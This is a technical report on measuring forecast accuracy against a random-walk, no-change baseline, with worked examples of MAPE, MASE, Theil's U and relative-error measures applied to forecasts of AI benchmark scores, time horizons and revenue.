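# Judging the error scores of AI forecasts against a random-walk baseline

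## Forecast errors and the no-change forecast

A forecast error is the difference between the predicted value and the actual value. Forecasters usually average many errors into one figure, such as "a mean absolute percentage error of 20%". That figure alone does not show whether the forecasts were any good, because some quantities hardly move in a year while others double within months. Forecasters therefore usually compare it with the error that a very simple rule would have made on the same quantity. The simplest rule in common use is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. No rule can be expected to do better on a random walk, a series that moves by unpredictable steps, so forecasters often call the no-change forecast a random-walk baseline.

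The forecasts discussed here are about AI and may come from a panel of experts, a prediction market, a curve drawn through past data or a language model. The methods for scoring them come mostly from economics and business, where researchers have compared forecasts of sales, prices and unemployment for decades.

### Errors and their averages

To score a forecast, one needs the predicted value, its target date, and the actual value later measured for that date. The forecast origin is the last data point the forecaster had, and the lead time is the time from that point to the target date. A forecaster who has this December's figure and predicts next December's has a lead time of twelve months. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this the forecast horizon, as does most of the literature. This report uses "lead time" because AI researchers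 use "time horizon" for a measure of ability, defined below.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define the error as the actual value minus the forecast. The textbook chapter *Error measures* turns the subtraction round, so that a forecast that is too high has a positive error. The disagreement disappears once one drops the sign: a forecast of 10 for an actual value of 8 has an absolute error of 2 under either convention. A single miss is weak evidence, since bad luck and a bad method look the same, and forecasters therefore average over many. The two commonest averages are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

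MAE = (|error 1| + … + |error n|) / n

RMSE = √( (error 1² + … + error n²) / n )

The MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the data, but the RMSE counts large misses more heavily. An example in *Error measures* shows that this can change which forecast scores better. Over ten months, the actual values alternate between 10 and 12. One forecast is 11 every month; its errors cancel out, so it has no bias, and its MAE is 1. Another forecast alternates with the actual values but is always 0.5 too low. It is biased, yet its MAE is only 0.5. If a single actual value changes from 10 to 20, the MAE becomes 1.8 for the flat forecast and 1.5 for the alternating one, which still has the lower error. The mean squared errors become 9 and 11.25, so the RMSEs are 3.0 and about 3.4, and the flat forecast now scores better on that measure.

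The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. If a quantity will probably stay near 10 but might reach 100, the mean is well above the median, so the best forecast depends on which error is used.

Neither average works across quantities with different units. Suppose Ann misses a length of time by 60 minutes and a test score by 4 percentage points, while Ben misses the same two targets by 30 minutes and 10 points. Averaging the raw numbers gives Ann 32 and Ben 20, so Ben looks like the better forecaster. If the times are in hours, Ann averages 2.5 and Ben 5.25, so Ann looks better even though the forecasts are the same. If they also forecast a company's revenue in single dollars, the error on revenue would far outweigh the other two.

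Errors can be hard to compare across series even when the units are the same. As *Error measures* points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a month and dismal for one that sells 30. Averages across such different series mostly reflect the biggest ones. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe how the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the results of the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series. He found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings and that the other 996 had little influence.

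Researchers therefore prefer scale-free measures, which do not depend on the units. The best known is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each miss by the actual value before averaging:

MAPE = (100% / n) × ( |error 1| / |actual 1| + … + |error n| / |actual n| )

Three invented numbers will do for a demonstration.

| Actual value | Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error |
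|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% |

The MAPE is (10 + 25 + 10) / 3 = 15%. It would be the same if the values were in cents or thousands of dollars. Two of the errors are 20 units each, but one counts two and a half times as much because its actual value is smaller. According to Hyndman and Koehler, most textbooks recommended the MAPE, and it was the primary measure of the M-Competition. The MAPE requires data with a meaningful zero, and it can become misleadingly large when actual values are close to zero.

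### Why the last value is the best forecast of a random walk

In a random walk, each value is the one before it plus a step that nobody can predict and that averages zero. A gambler's winnings on a fair coin follow one: from 100, a bet of 5 leads to 95 or 105 with equal chances, and the next bet starts from wherever the last one ended. Write y(T) for the last known value and s for the steps. Then the value at a lead time of h steps, and its expected value given everything known at time T, are

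y(T+h) = y(T) + s(T+1) + … + s(T+h)

expected y(T+h) = y(T) + 0 + … + 0 = y(T)

The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast, so the best forecast by that measure is the last value, y(T), at every lead time. If the steps are symmetric, as with the coin, y(T) is also the median and therefore has the smallest expected absolute error.

If the steps are independent, with mean zero and the same variance v, a forecaster who predicts y(T) + c for the value h steps ahead has an expected squared error of h × v + c². The first term comes from the steps, and no forecaster can remove it. Departing from the last value adds the second term, whether c is positive or negative. The no-change forecast has c = 0, so its RMSE is proportional to the square root of h and doubles when the lead time quadruples. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the lead time fixed. If the steps have a nonzero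 mean, the series is a random walk with drift, and the best forecast adds that mean to the last value for each step ahead.

Other names for the no-change forecast include the naive, persistence and random-walk forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues write that on a true random walk, more complex methods have no predictive power beyond it, and any lead they show in a test is luck. They count stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the real series that come close to a random walk. They also warn that no-change forecasts look impressive on a chart because their line is the line of actual values shifted one step to the right, so the two run close together. A complex model trained on such a series tends to produce much the same chart, so the chart can't be used to judge whether the model has learned anything.

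*4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper on a free forecasting program, gives a worked example of how an evaluation can mislead if it omits the no-change forecast. The data are 288 simulated months of an economy, and the task is to predict next month's unemployment rate from five other series. The program tries ten configurations of its learning algorithms, selects one called gradient boosting, and tests it on the last 58 months. The model accounts for 87% of the variation in unemployment in those months, while the no-change forecast, which requires no model, accounts for 92%. The RMSE is 0.224 for the model and 0.183 for the no-change forecast. On the months used for training, however, the model's error is less than half that of the no-change forecast. The gap on the test months falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the example does not establish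 that the model is worse, only that it did not beat the no-change forecast in this test.

This happens outside simulations too. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Steve Morlidge, who found that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than the no-change forecast. The comparison has therefore become a minimum standard. The review *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020) recommends testing any new method at least against naive methods such as the random walk, and also against popular general-purpose methods.

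### The same MAPE on two series

Two invented series each start at 100. One rises by 2 a year and the other triples every year. Each year for three years, a forecaster predicts both series one year ahead, and every forecast is 10% too high.

| | Slow series | Tripling series |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values, starting year and three more | 100, 102, 104, 106 | 100, 300, 900, 2,700 |
| Forecasts for the last three years | 112.2, 114.4, 116.6 | 330, 990, 2,970 |
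| No-change forecasts for the same years | 100, 102, 104 | 100, 300, 900 |
| MAPE of the forecaster | 10% | 10% |
| MAPE of the no-change forecast | 1.9% | 66.7% |
| Forecaster's MAPE divided by the no-change MAPE | 5.2 | 0.15 |

On the slow series, the forecaster's 10% error is poor, because repeating last year's figure would have given an error about a fifth as large. On the tripling series, the same 10% is excellent, at less than a sixth of the error from repeating last year's figure. The MAPE is identical in the two columns because it divides the error by the size of the actual value, which has no bearing on how far a series tends to move.

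How good an error score is also depends on the lead time. If the slow series keeps rising by 2 a year, it reaches 120 after ten years, and the no-change forecast made at the start is then off by 16.7%. A 10% error at that lead time would be respectable. Judging a MAPE of 10% therefore requires knowing at least the lead time and the error of the no-change forecast at that lead time. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed, includes a comparison of this kind.

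The no-change forecast is a weak baseline for the tripling series. Anyone who had noticed the growth could beat it, and a forecaster who predicted another tripling would have made no error.

### What forecasts about AI predict

AI forecasts cover several kinds of quantity, so their errors come in different units. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, so errors in forecasting that score are measured in percentage points.

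METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing (or 80%, where stated). Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so forecast errors are in minutes or hours. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an AI system can work by itself. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is 3.3-fold growth per year, much closer to the tripling series than to the slow one.

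The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Its points are arbitrary units, which Epoch AI fixed by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Company revenue is the money an AI developer takes in over a stated period, in dollars. Press reports often give a yearly rate, calculated by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. A milestone date is the day a named event first happens, such as an AI system winning a particular contest, and a forecaster can miss it by months or years. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event, such as a cyberattack costing more than a stated amount, will occur before a deadline. The actual value is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, and the usual baseline is the past frequency of such events.

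For some of these quantities the actual value is itself an estimate that can change after the forecast is made, so whoever scores the forecast has to decide in advance which version to use. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and by May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model.

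Forecasts with the same percentage error may also misjudge progress by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten would have the same percentage error in either range, but it would misjudge progress far less in the first.

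## Measures that divide by the random walk's error

Forecasters can build the comparison with the no-change forecast into the error measure by dividing the forecast's error by the no-change error. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) describes two stock-market papers whose results look different after such a comparison. In one, the developers presented a model with an RMSE of 84 as better than several earlier models, although the stock indices it predicted moved by 83 on average. In the other, the error was 1.3%, but the price moved by only about 1.2% a day. The first comparison is rough, since an RMSE is normally larger than an average of absolute moves. Still, neither error is a reason to prefer the model to yesterday's price.

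Statisticians have proposed many such ratios, and two of them can give opposite verdicts on the same forecasts.

### A worked example

An invented series has six past values: 20, 23, 21, 26, 24 and 27. A forecaster predicts the next four values one step ahead, learning each actual value before making the next forecast.

| Period | Actual value | Forecast | No-change forecast | Forecaster's absolute error | No-change absolute error | Relative error |
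|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 30 | 33 | 31 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 38 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 35 | 38 | 38 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The simplest ratio is the relative MAE, which averages first and divides afterwards:

relative MAE = MAE of the forecast / MAE of the no-change forecast = 3 / 4 = 0.75

The forecaster's average error was a quarter smaller than the no-change forecast's. Dividing the forecaster's error by the no-change forecast's also works with other averages, such as the RMSE.

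Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is older and comes in two versions that share a name. Signorell, in *TheilU*, a manual page for statistical software, traces U1 to a book Theil published in 1958 and U2 to one from 1966, and recommends U2. Theil defined U2 in terms of changes from the last known value:

U2 = √( sum of (predicted change − actual change)² / sum of (actual change)² )

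Both changes in the numerator are measured from the same last value, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary forecast error. The actual change in the denominator is the error of the no-change forecast. U2 is therefore the forecaster's RMSE divided by the no-change RMSE, here √(38/90) = 0.65. It is lower than the relative MAE because squaring gives more weight to the no-change forecast's one large miss, in period 9. Some versions first divide every change by the last value, which gives a U2 of 0.62 on these data.

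U1 divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean square of the actual values and that of the forecasts, so it always lies between 0 and 1 and involves no comparison with the no-change forecast. The forecaster has a U1 of 0.046 and the no-change forecast 0.073, so both look nearly perfect. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which U1 also ranks two forecasts wrongly. The actual values alternate between −1 and 1. The first forecast is 0 in all but the last of ten periods, and the second is always three times the actual value. The first has the smaller error in every period, and its U2 is 0.50, against 1.00 for the second. But its U1 is worse, at 0.96 against 0.50, because U1 equals 1 for any forecast that consists only of zeros, and this one nearly does. Anyone who reads a "Theil's U" in a report therefore needs to know whether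 it is U1 or U2.

Other measures divide first and average afterwards. The mean relative absolute error (MRAE) is the plain average of the four relative errors in the table:

MRAE = (0.5 + 3 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 1.25

By this measure the forecaster did 25% worse than the no-change forecast. This is because in period 8 the no-change forecast happened to miss by only 1, so an ordinary miss of 3 became a relative error of 3. The median relative absolute error is less sensitive to unusually small no-change errors like this one, and is 0.75. The geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE) multiplies the n relative errors and takes the nth root. Here the product of the four errors is also 0.75, and its fourth root is 0.93.

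Chen and colleagues propose limiting the effect of small denominators by adding the forecaster's own error to the denominator, so that no ratio can exceed 1. The four bounded ratios are 1/3, 3/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and their mean is 0.479. Dividing that mean by one minus itself converts it back to a relative error of 0.92.

The MASE takes its denominator from the past data. The five steps between the six past values were 3, 2, 5, 2 and 3, which average 3:

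MASE = MAE of the forecast / average absolute one-step change in the past data = 3 / 3 = 1.00

If the series has a season of m periods, the no-change forecast can repeat the value from one season earlier. A shop that expects last December's sales this December is using this seasonal no-change forecast. The MASE then takes its denominator from changes over m periods:

seasonal MASE = MAE of the forecast / average of |value at t − value at t−m| in the past data

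If the invented values are half-yearly, m = 2. The past changes over two periods are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which average 2, so the seasonal MASE is 3 / 2 = 1.5.

| Measure | Result for the same four forecasts |
|---|---|
| Theil's U2 | 0.65 |
| Relative MAE | 0.75 |
| Median relative absolute error | 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues' bounded measure | 0.92 |
| GMRAE | 0.93 |
| MASE | 1.00 |
| MRAE | 1.25 |
| Seasonal MASE (m = 2) | 1.50 |

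Despite a seasonal MASE of 1.5, the forecaster had a smaller average error on the four new values than the seasonal no-change forecast would have had. The forecaster missed them by 3, while the no-change forecast would have missed them by 7, 3, 7 and 5, an average of 5.5. The MASE is above 1 because the series moved more in the new periods than in the old ones.

### Why Hyndman and Koehler rejected the older measures

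Relative-error measures had strong support before the MASE existed. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy tested error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. They judged each measure on criteria including reliability, resistance to outliers and usefulness for decisions. They recommended the GMRAE for fitting a model to a set of series, and the median relative absolute error for choosing between methods on a small number of series.

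Hyndman and Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that these measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. They tried four simple forecasting methods on three real series: monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, monthly sales of a lubricant, and series N0472 from the M3 forecasting competition. N0472 contains equal consecutive values, so the no-change error is sometimes zero and the relative error infinite. If the forecast under test is itself the no-change forecast, the relative error is zero divided by zero. Of all the measures they tried, only the MASE gave usable results on all three series.

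Leaving out the zeros does not solve the problem, because errors close to zero remain. On a series that can take any value, the chance that the no-change error falls below some small amount is roughly proportional to that amount. Halving the denominator doubles the ratio, so relative errors above 20 are about half as common as those above 10, and those above 40 are about half as common as those above 20. The doubling in size offsets the halving in frequency, so each further range (10 to 20, 20 to 40, and so on) adds about the same amount to the expected value, and the sum grows without limit. This is why relative errors have, as Hyndman and Koehler put it, an undefined mean and infinite variance. In practice, the MRAE of a large sample can depend mainly on the few targets for which the no-change forecast was almost exactly right.

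The relative MAE largely avoids this problem because it averages errors before dividing, and one lucky no-change forecast hardly alters an average of fifty. But it needs several forecasts of the same series. Many tests forecast from a single origin, so each series supplies only one forecast at each lead time. The relative MAE at twelve steps, for example, is then one forecast error divided by one random-walk error, with all the faults of a single relative error.

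The MASE's denominator uses only past data, so one forecast per series is enough. The denominator is zero only if every past value is the same. But the denominator doesn't measure the no-change forecast's error on the targets being scored.

### A MASE above 1 at longer lead times

Hyndman and Koehler explain that a MASE of 2 means the errors were about twice as large as the one-step errors of the no-change forecast in the past data. Software documentation often shortens this. PerMetrics' *MASE*, a page in a software library's manual, states that a model with a MASE above 1 performs worse than the naive baseline. SAP's *Expected MASE* gives the same interpretation for an error taken over all lead times, and calls the naive model "lag1". This interpretation is wrong if the denominator contains one-step errors and the forecasts look further ahead. With monthly data, for example, the error of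 a forecast made a year ahead reflects twelve months of movement but is divided by errors that reflect only one month.

For a random walk without drift, it is possible to work out how large the difference is. Let the steps be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The no-change error at a lead time of h steps is the sum of h such steps, which is also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ√h. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So

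expected absolute no-change error at h steps = √(2/π) × σ × √h

expected absolute no-change error at one step = √(2/π) × σ

expected MASE of the no-change forecast at h steps = √h

The last line is the first divided by the second. This assumes there is enough past data for the denominator to be close to its expected value. With little past data, the expected MASE is slightly higher.

| Lead time in steps | Expected no-change MASE at that lead time | Average over all steps up to it | Relative error of a forecast with a MASE of 2 at that lead time |
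|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.44 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 4.90 | 3.36 | 0.41 |

A MASE of 2 at 12 steps therefore beats the no-change forecast, because it is 42% below the 3.46 expected from that forecast. If the 2 is an average over steps 1 to 12, the margin is smaller, because the no-change forecast's expected average is 2.44. At one step, a MASE of 2 means that the forecast's error was twice what would be expected from the no-change forecast.

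If a method keeps scoring 2 at 12 steps over many targets, the series probably contain something predictable, such as drift.

The √h result also depends on how the series moves. If each value is an independent draw around a fixed average, like the total of two dice, two values differ by the same amount on average whether they are one step or twelve steps apart. The expected no-change MASE is then 1 at every lead time, and a MASE of 2 at 12 steps is a bad result. In a random walk with drift, the drift adds up in proportion to h and eventually outgrows √h. Even without drift, the ratio depends on the distribution of the step sizes. A gambler who stakes the same amount on every toss of a fair coin is one stake away from the starting point after one toss. After two tosses the average distance is still one stake, because the bets cancel out half the time, and after twelve it is 2.71 stakes instead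 of √12, or 3.46. With RMSEs in place of MAEs, the ratio would be √h for the gambler too.

For a real series, it is safer to divide the forecast's MASE by the no-change forecast's MASE, calculated on the same targets at the same lead time. The scaling error from the past data then cancels out, leaving the relative MAE. In the worked example, dividing the forecast's MASE of 1 by the no-change forecast's MASE of 4/3 gives a relative MAE of 0.75.

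The opposite inference, from a MASE below 1 to a win over the no-change forecast, is usually safer, because on a random walk a longer lead time only makes a MASE below 1 harder to achieve. mlr3forecast's *mlr measures fcst.mase*, another software manual, makes this inference. It fails if the series became calmer after the past data ended. If the average step was 3 in the past data and is 1 in the new data, a forecaster who misses by 2 has a MASE of 0.67 but twice the error of the no-change forecast one step ahead. Chen and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the size of the period-to-period changes remains stable. Exponential growth violates it because past steps were smaller than present ones.

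### Testing whether two forecasts are equally accurate

One of two forecasts nearly always has the lower average error, if only by luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from a loss, a number that expresses how bad each miss was, such as the absolute or the squared error. For every target, the tester subtracts one forecast's loss from the other's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

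DM = average loss difference / standard error of that average

If the two forecasts are equally accurate and there are enough targets, DM approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 would then occur only 5% of the time, so it counts as evidence that one forecast is better. In the worked example, subtracting the forecaster's absolute errors from those of the no-change forecast gives 2, −2, 4 and 0. These differences average 1, with a standard error of 1.29, so DM is 0.77. Four targets are far too few for the normal approximation, but the result gives no reason to think that the forecaster's lead is more than luck.

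*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) argues for the MASE using the Diebold-Mariano test of equal forecast accuracy. The test statistic is approximately normal in large samples only if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Absolute scaled errors meet that condition whenever absolute errors do, because the MASE divides all the errors in a series by one constant. Relative errors do not meet it, because the no-change error in the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. Percentage errors have a similar problem when actual values are near zero.

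Franses checked the argument by simulation. He generated 2,000 values of a series that depends equally on two predictors, and gave one predictor to each of two models so that neither had an advantage. The models forecast the last 1,000 values one step ahead, and he calculated DM with six losses. Over 10,000 repetitions, the DM values for squared errors, absolute errors and absolute scaled errors followed the expected normal distribution. The distributions for relative errors and two kinds of percentage error were far from normal, and they also changed when he changed the averages of the predictors. Applying the usual ±1.96 threshold to these measures would therefore find differences at some rate other than the intended 5%.

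The argument is a stronger case against using relative or percentage errors in this test than for using the MASE in particular. On a single series, scaling divides both the average loss difference and its standard error by the same constant, which cancels. Dividing all the errors in the worked example by 3 leaves DM at 0.77. The test gives the same result for scaled and unscaled absolute errors, so anyone comparing two methods on one series can use the plain MAE. Franses's simulations also cover only one-step forecasts. Forecasts made further ahead have overlapping errors because one surprise affects several of them, and the standard error has to allow for this.

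### Averaging ratios over many series

Scaling matters when an average covers several series, and the MASE has critics on this point. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that the MASE over many series is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios. Each ratio is the forecaster's MAE on one series divided by the no-change MAE used as the scale, and its weight is the number of forecasts for that series.

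The main objection to taking an arithmetic mean of these ratios is that it favours the baseline. Suppose a method halves the no-change error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, so the no-change forecast appears to be better. If the method is used as the baseline instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the average is still 1.25, so whichever forecast is not the baseline looks 25% worse.

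The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, whichever method serves as the baseline. Davydenko and Fildes therefore propose the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE), a weighted geometric mean of the relative MAEs:

AvgRelMAE = exp( sum of n × ln(relative MAE) / sum of n )

where n is the number of forecasts for each series. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also made two forecasts of a second series, with a relative MAE of 1.5. The weighted arithmetic mean is (4 × 0.75 + 2 × 1.5) / 6 = 1.00, which is a tie. The AvgRelMAE is 0.94, a lead of 6% for the forecaster.

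*Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) sets out a procedure for this. Both MAEs must come from the new data and the same lead time, which avoids the mismatch that makes a MASE of 2 hard to interpret. If a few series have extreme ratios, the evaluator drops the top and bottom 5% of ratios before averaging. The baseline can be the no-change forecast or another method. Franses (2019) argues that an IMA(1,1) model is often a better baseline than the random walk. Its forecast is an average of past values, weighted toward recent ones, which helps when the last value is partly noise.

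Whether the arithmetic mean of the error ratios is biased depends on what the average is for. Suppose the no-change forecast has an error of 10 on each of two series, and a method halves one error and doubles the other. Its errors are 5 and 20, which average 12.5, so someone whose losses are proportional to the error is 25% worse off. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25, which matches that loss, while the geometric mean is 1, which implies no change. The geometric mean is better for measuring the proportion by which a method typically raises or lowers the error.

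The objection applies to comparing an average MASE with 1, but not to ranking two methods by their average MASE on the same set of series. Each series has the same denominator for both methods, so the denominators only affect how much weight each series gets in the average.

Davydenko and Fildes also object to small denominators, which can distort both uses. Small denominators are most likely in short series, where past changes may have been small by chance. Suppose a method has a MASE of 0.8 on each of nine series. On a tenth series, where the average past step was only 0.1, the method misses by 3, which gives a MASE of 30. The arithmetic mean over the ten series is 3.7, and a rival could rank higher because of the tenth series alone. The geometric mean is 1.15, so using it reduces the influence of the extreme ratio but doesn't remove it.

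One error very close to zero can pull the geometric mean down sharply, so it favours methods that are often almost exactly right and occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes demonstrate this for the GMRAE with two simulated methods that have the same RMSE. One has normally distributed errors, while the other has more very small errors and more very large ones. The GMRAE of the erratic method relative to the steady one is 0.69, which makes the erratic method look 31% better. When they reduced the steady method's errors so that the erratic method's RMSE was 10% higher, the GMRAE still favoured the erratic method, at 0.76. The AvgRelMAE is less affected because it averages the errors within each series first. With only one forecast per series, however, it is identical to the GMRAE, and Davydenko and Fildes consider the bias negligible only above about four or five forecasts per series. A test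 with a single forecast origin and one lead time has only one forecast per series, so the MASE is more practical there.

In practice, the measures can differ only modestly. Davydenko and Fildes tested whether experts' changes improved monthly sales forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. The company's experts had altered 4,779 of the 6,882 statistical forecasts by hand. Their changes lowered the MASE of those forecasts from 0.96 to 0.90, an improvement of about 6%. Measured by the AvgRelMAE, with the statistical forecasts as the baseline, the improvement was 10%. Both measures also showed a large gain where the experts had lowered a forecast. Where they had raised one, the MASE was 0.97 before and after, while the AvgRelMAE showed a 4% improvement that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

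## Small, zero and arbitrary denominators

Many organisations still score their forecasts by percentage errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used them, more than used absolute or squared errors. A percentage is easy to explain, but the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides by the actual value, so it needs actual values well above zero and a scale with a meaningful zero. AI forecasts often fail one of these conditions, because scores on new benchmarks tend to start near 0% and some capability scales have no real zero. Even with suitable data, the MAPE favours forecasts that are too low.

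### Actual values at or near zero

When the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast has an infinite percentage error. A correct forecast of zero has an undefined percentage error, because it is zero divided by zero. Two of the three series in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* contain zeros, and so do many counts of AI incidents. Hewamalage and colleagues report that some software skips these targets. If a forecaster predicted 40% on a benchmark where every model then scored 0%, such software would leave the error out of the forecaster's score.

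Values slightly above zero are harder to notice than zeros because the software still returns a number. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of interactive puzzles on which the best AI model at first scored about 0.5%. A forecast of 5% would have missed by 4.5 percentage points, or 900% of the actual value. If the forecaster had been off by 5% on each of nine other targets, this miss would have raised the MAPE from 5% to 94.5%. In a real set of AI forecasts, a question about public concern dominates the MAPE in the same way.

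Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast that score and two others. Ann gets the other two exactly right, while Ben's forecasts are all half the actual value.

| | Actual score | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Second benchmark | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Third benchmark | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| MAE | | 1.5 points | 23.4 points |
| MAPE | | 300% | 50% |

Ben has the better MAPE even though he missed two of the scores by 30 and 40 points.

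### Why the MAPE rewards low forecasts

If a quantity can't be negative, the lowest sensible forecast is zero, which has an error of 100%. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out that forecasts that are too high have no such limit. If the actual value is 300, a forecast of 100 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 900 has an error of 200%, although each is wrong by a factor of three.

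Dividing the error by the actual value makes the no-change forecast look better than it should on a growing series. Suppose a company's revenue triples from $100 million to $300 million. The no-change forecast misses by 67% and a forecast of $900 million misses by 200%, although both are wrong by a factor of three.

A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome can lower the expected MAPE by guessing low. For the roll of a fair die, the mean, 3.5, has the smallest expected squared error, but its expected percentage error is 71%. A forecast of 2 has the lowest expected percentage error, 52%. An error of one unit counts as 100% when the roll is 1 but only 17% when it is 6, which is why the best forecast is below the mean.

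The same reasoning works for any positive quantity. If p(y) is the probability density of the actual value y, then the expected absolute percentage error of a forecast f is

expected error = ∫ (|f − y| / y) × p(y) dy = ∫ |f − y| × (p(y) / y) dy

The second form is an expected absolute error with each outcome weighted by p(y)/y instead of p(y). Raising f slightly increases the error for outcomes below f and reduces it for outcomes above. The minimum is therefore where the weights on the two sides are equal:

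∫ from 0 to f of p(y)/y dy = ∫ from f to ∞ of p(y)/y dy

The best forecast is thus the median of the density obtained by dividing the original density by y and rescaling it to total 1. Gneiting derives this from a general theorem about weighted errors. For the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The running total first exceeds half of that at a roll of 2, so the best forecast is 2.

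Forecasters often describe their uncertainty about revenue or time horizons with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Let x = ln y have mean m and standard deviation σ, so that the true median of y is exp(m). Dividing by y is the same as multiplying by exp(−x), and completing the square gives

exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²) × exp(−x) = constant × exp(−(x − (m − σ²))² / 2σ²)

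This is again a normal curve with the same width, but its centre has moved from m to m − σ². Therefore

MAPE-optimal forecast = true median × exp(−σ²)

West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, reaches the same result and notes that this forecast is the mode, the peak of the lognormal density. The table gives the forecast's size for several degrees of uncertainty. With σ = ln 2, for example, the actual value has a 68% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the median.

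| 68% chance of being within a factor of | MAPE-optimal forecast, as a share of the true median | Expected MAPE when forecasting the true median | Expected MAPE of the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 34% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 133% | 73% |

The effect is negligible when there is little uncertainty, which may be why it is rarely a problem for people who forecast next month's sales of a steady product. It becomes large when the uncertainty is wide. For example, if a forecaster's median for a time horizon is 100 hours and the uncertainty is a factor of 3, the forecast with the best expected MAPE is 30 hours. Submitting the median instead nearly doubles the expected MAPE.

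In an extreme case, Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knows how the price is generated and predicts its true expected value each day. The "optimist" always predicts 5 and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but her misses average about 258,000 times the actual price, against 14,000 times for the pessimist, because the price is sometimes almost zero and any ordinary forecast is then too high by an enormous factor. A fourth forecaster, who predicts one ten-billionth every day, has the lowest MAPE, at 100%.

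Here the density near zero is so high that p(y)/y integrates to infinity and has no median. West warns of the same problem when the logarithm of the quantity follows a t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. Every positive forecast then has an infinite expected percentage error, while a forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100%.

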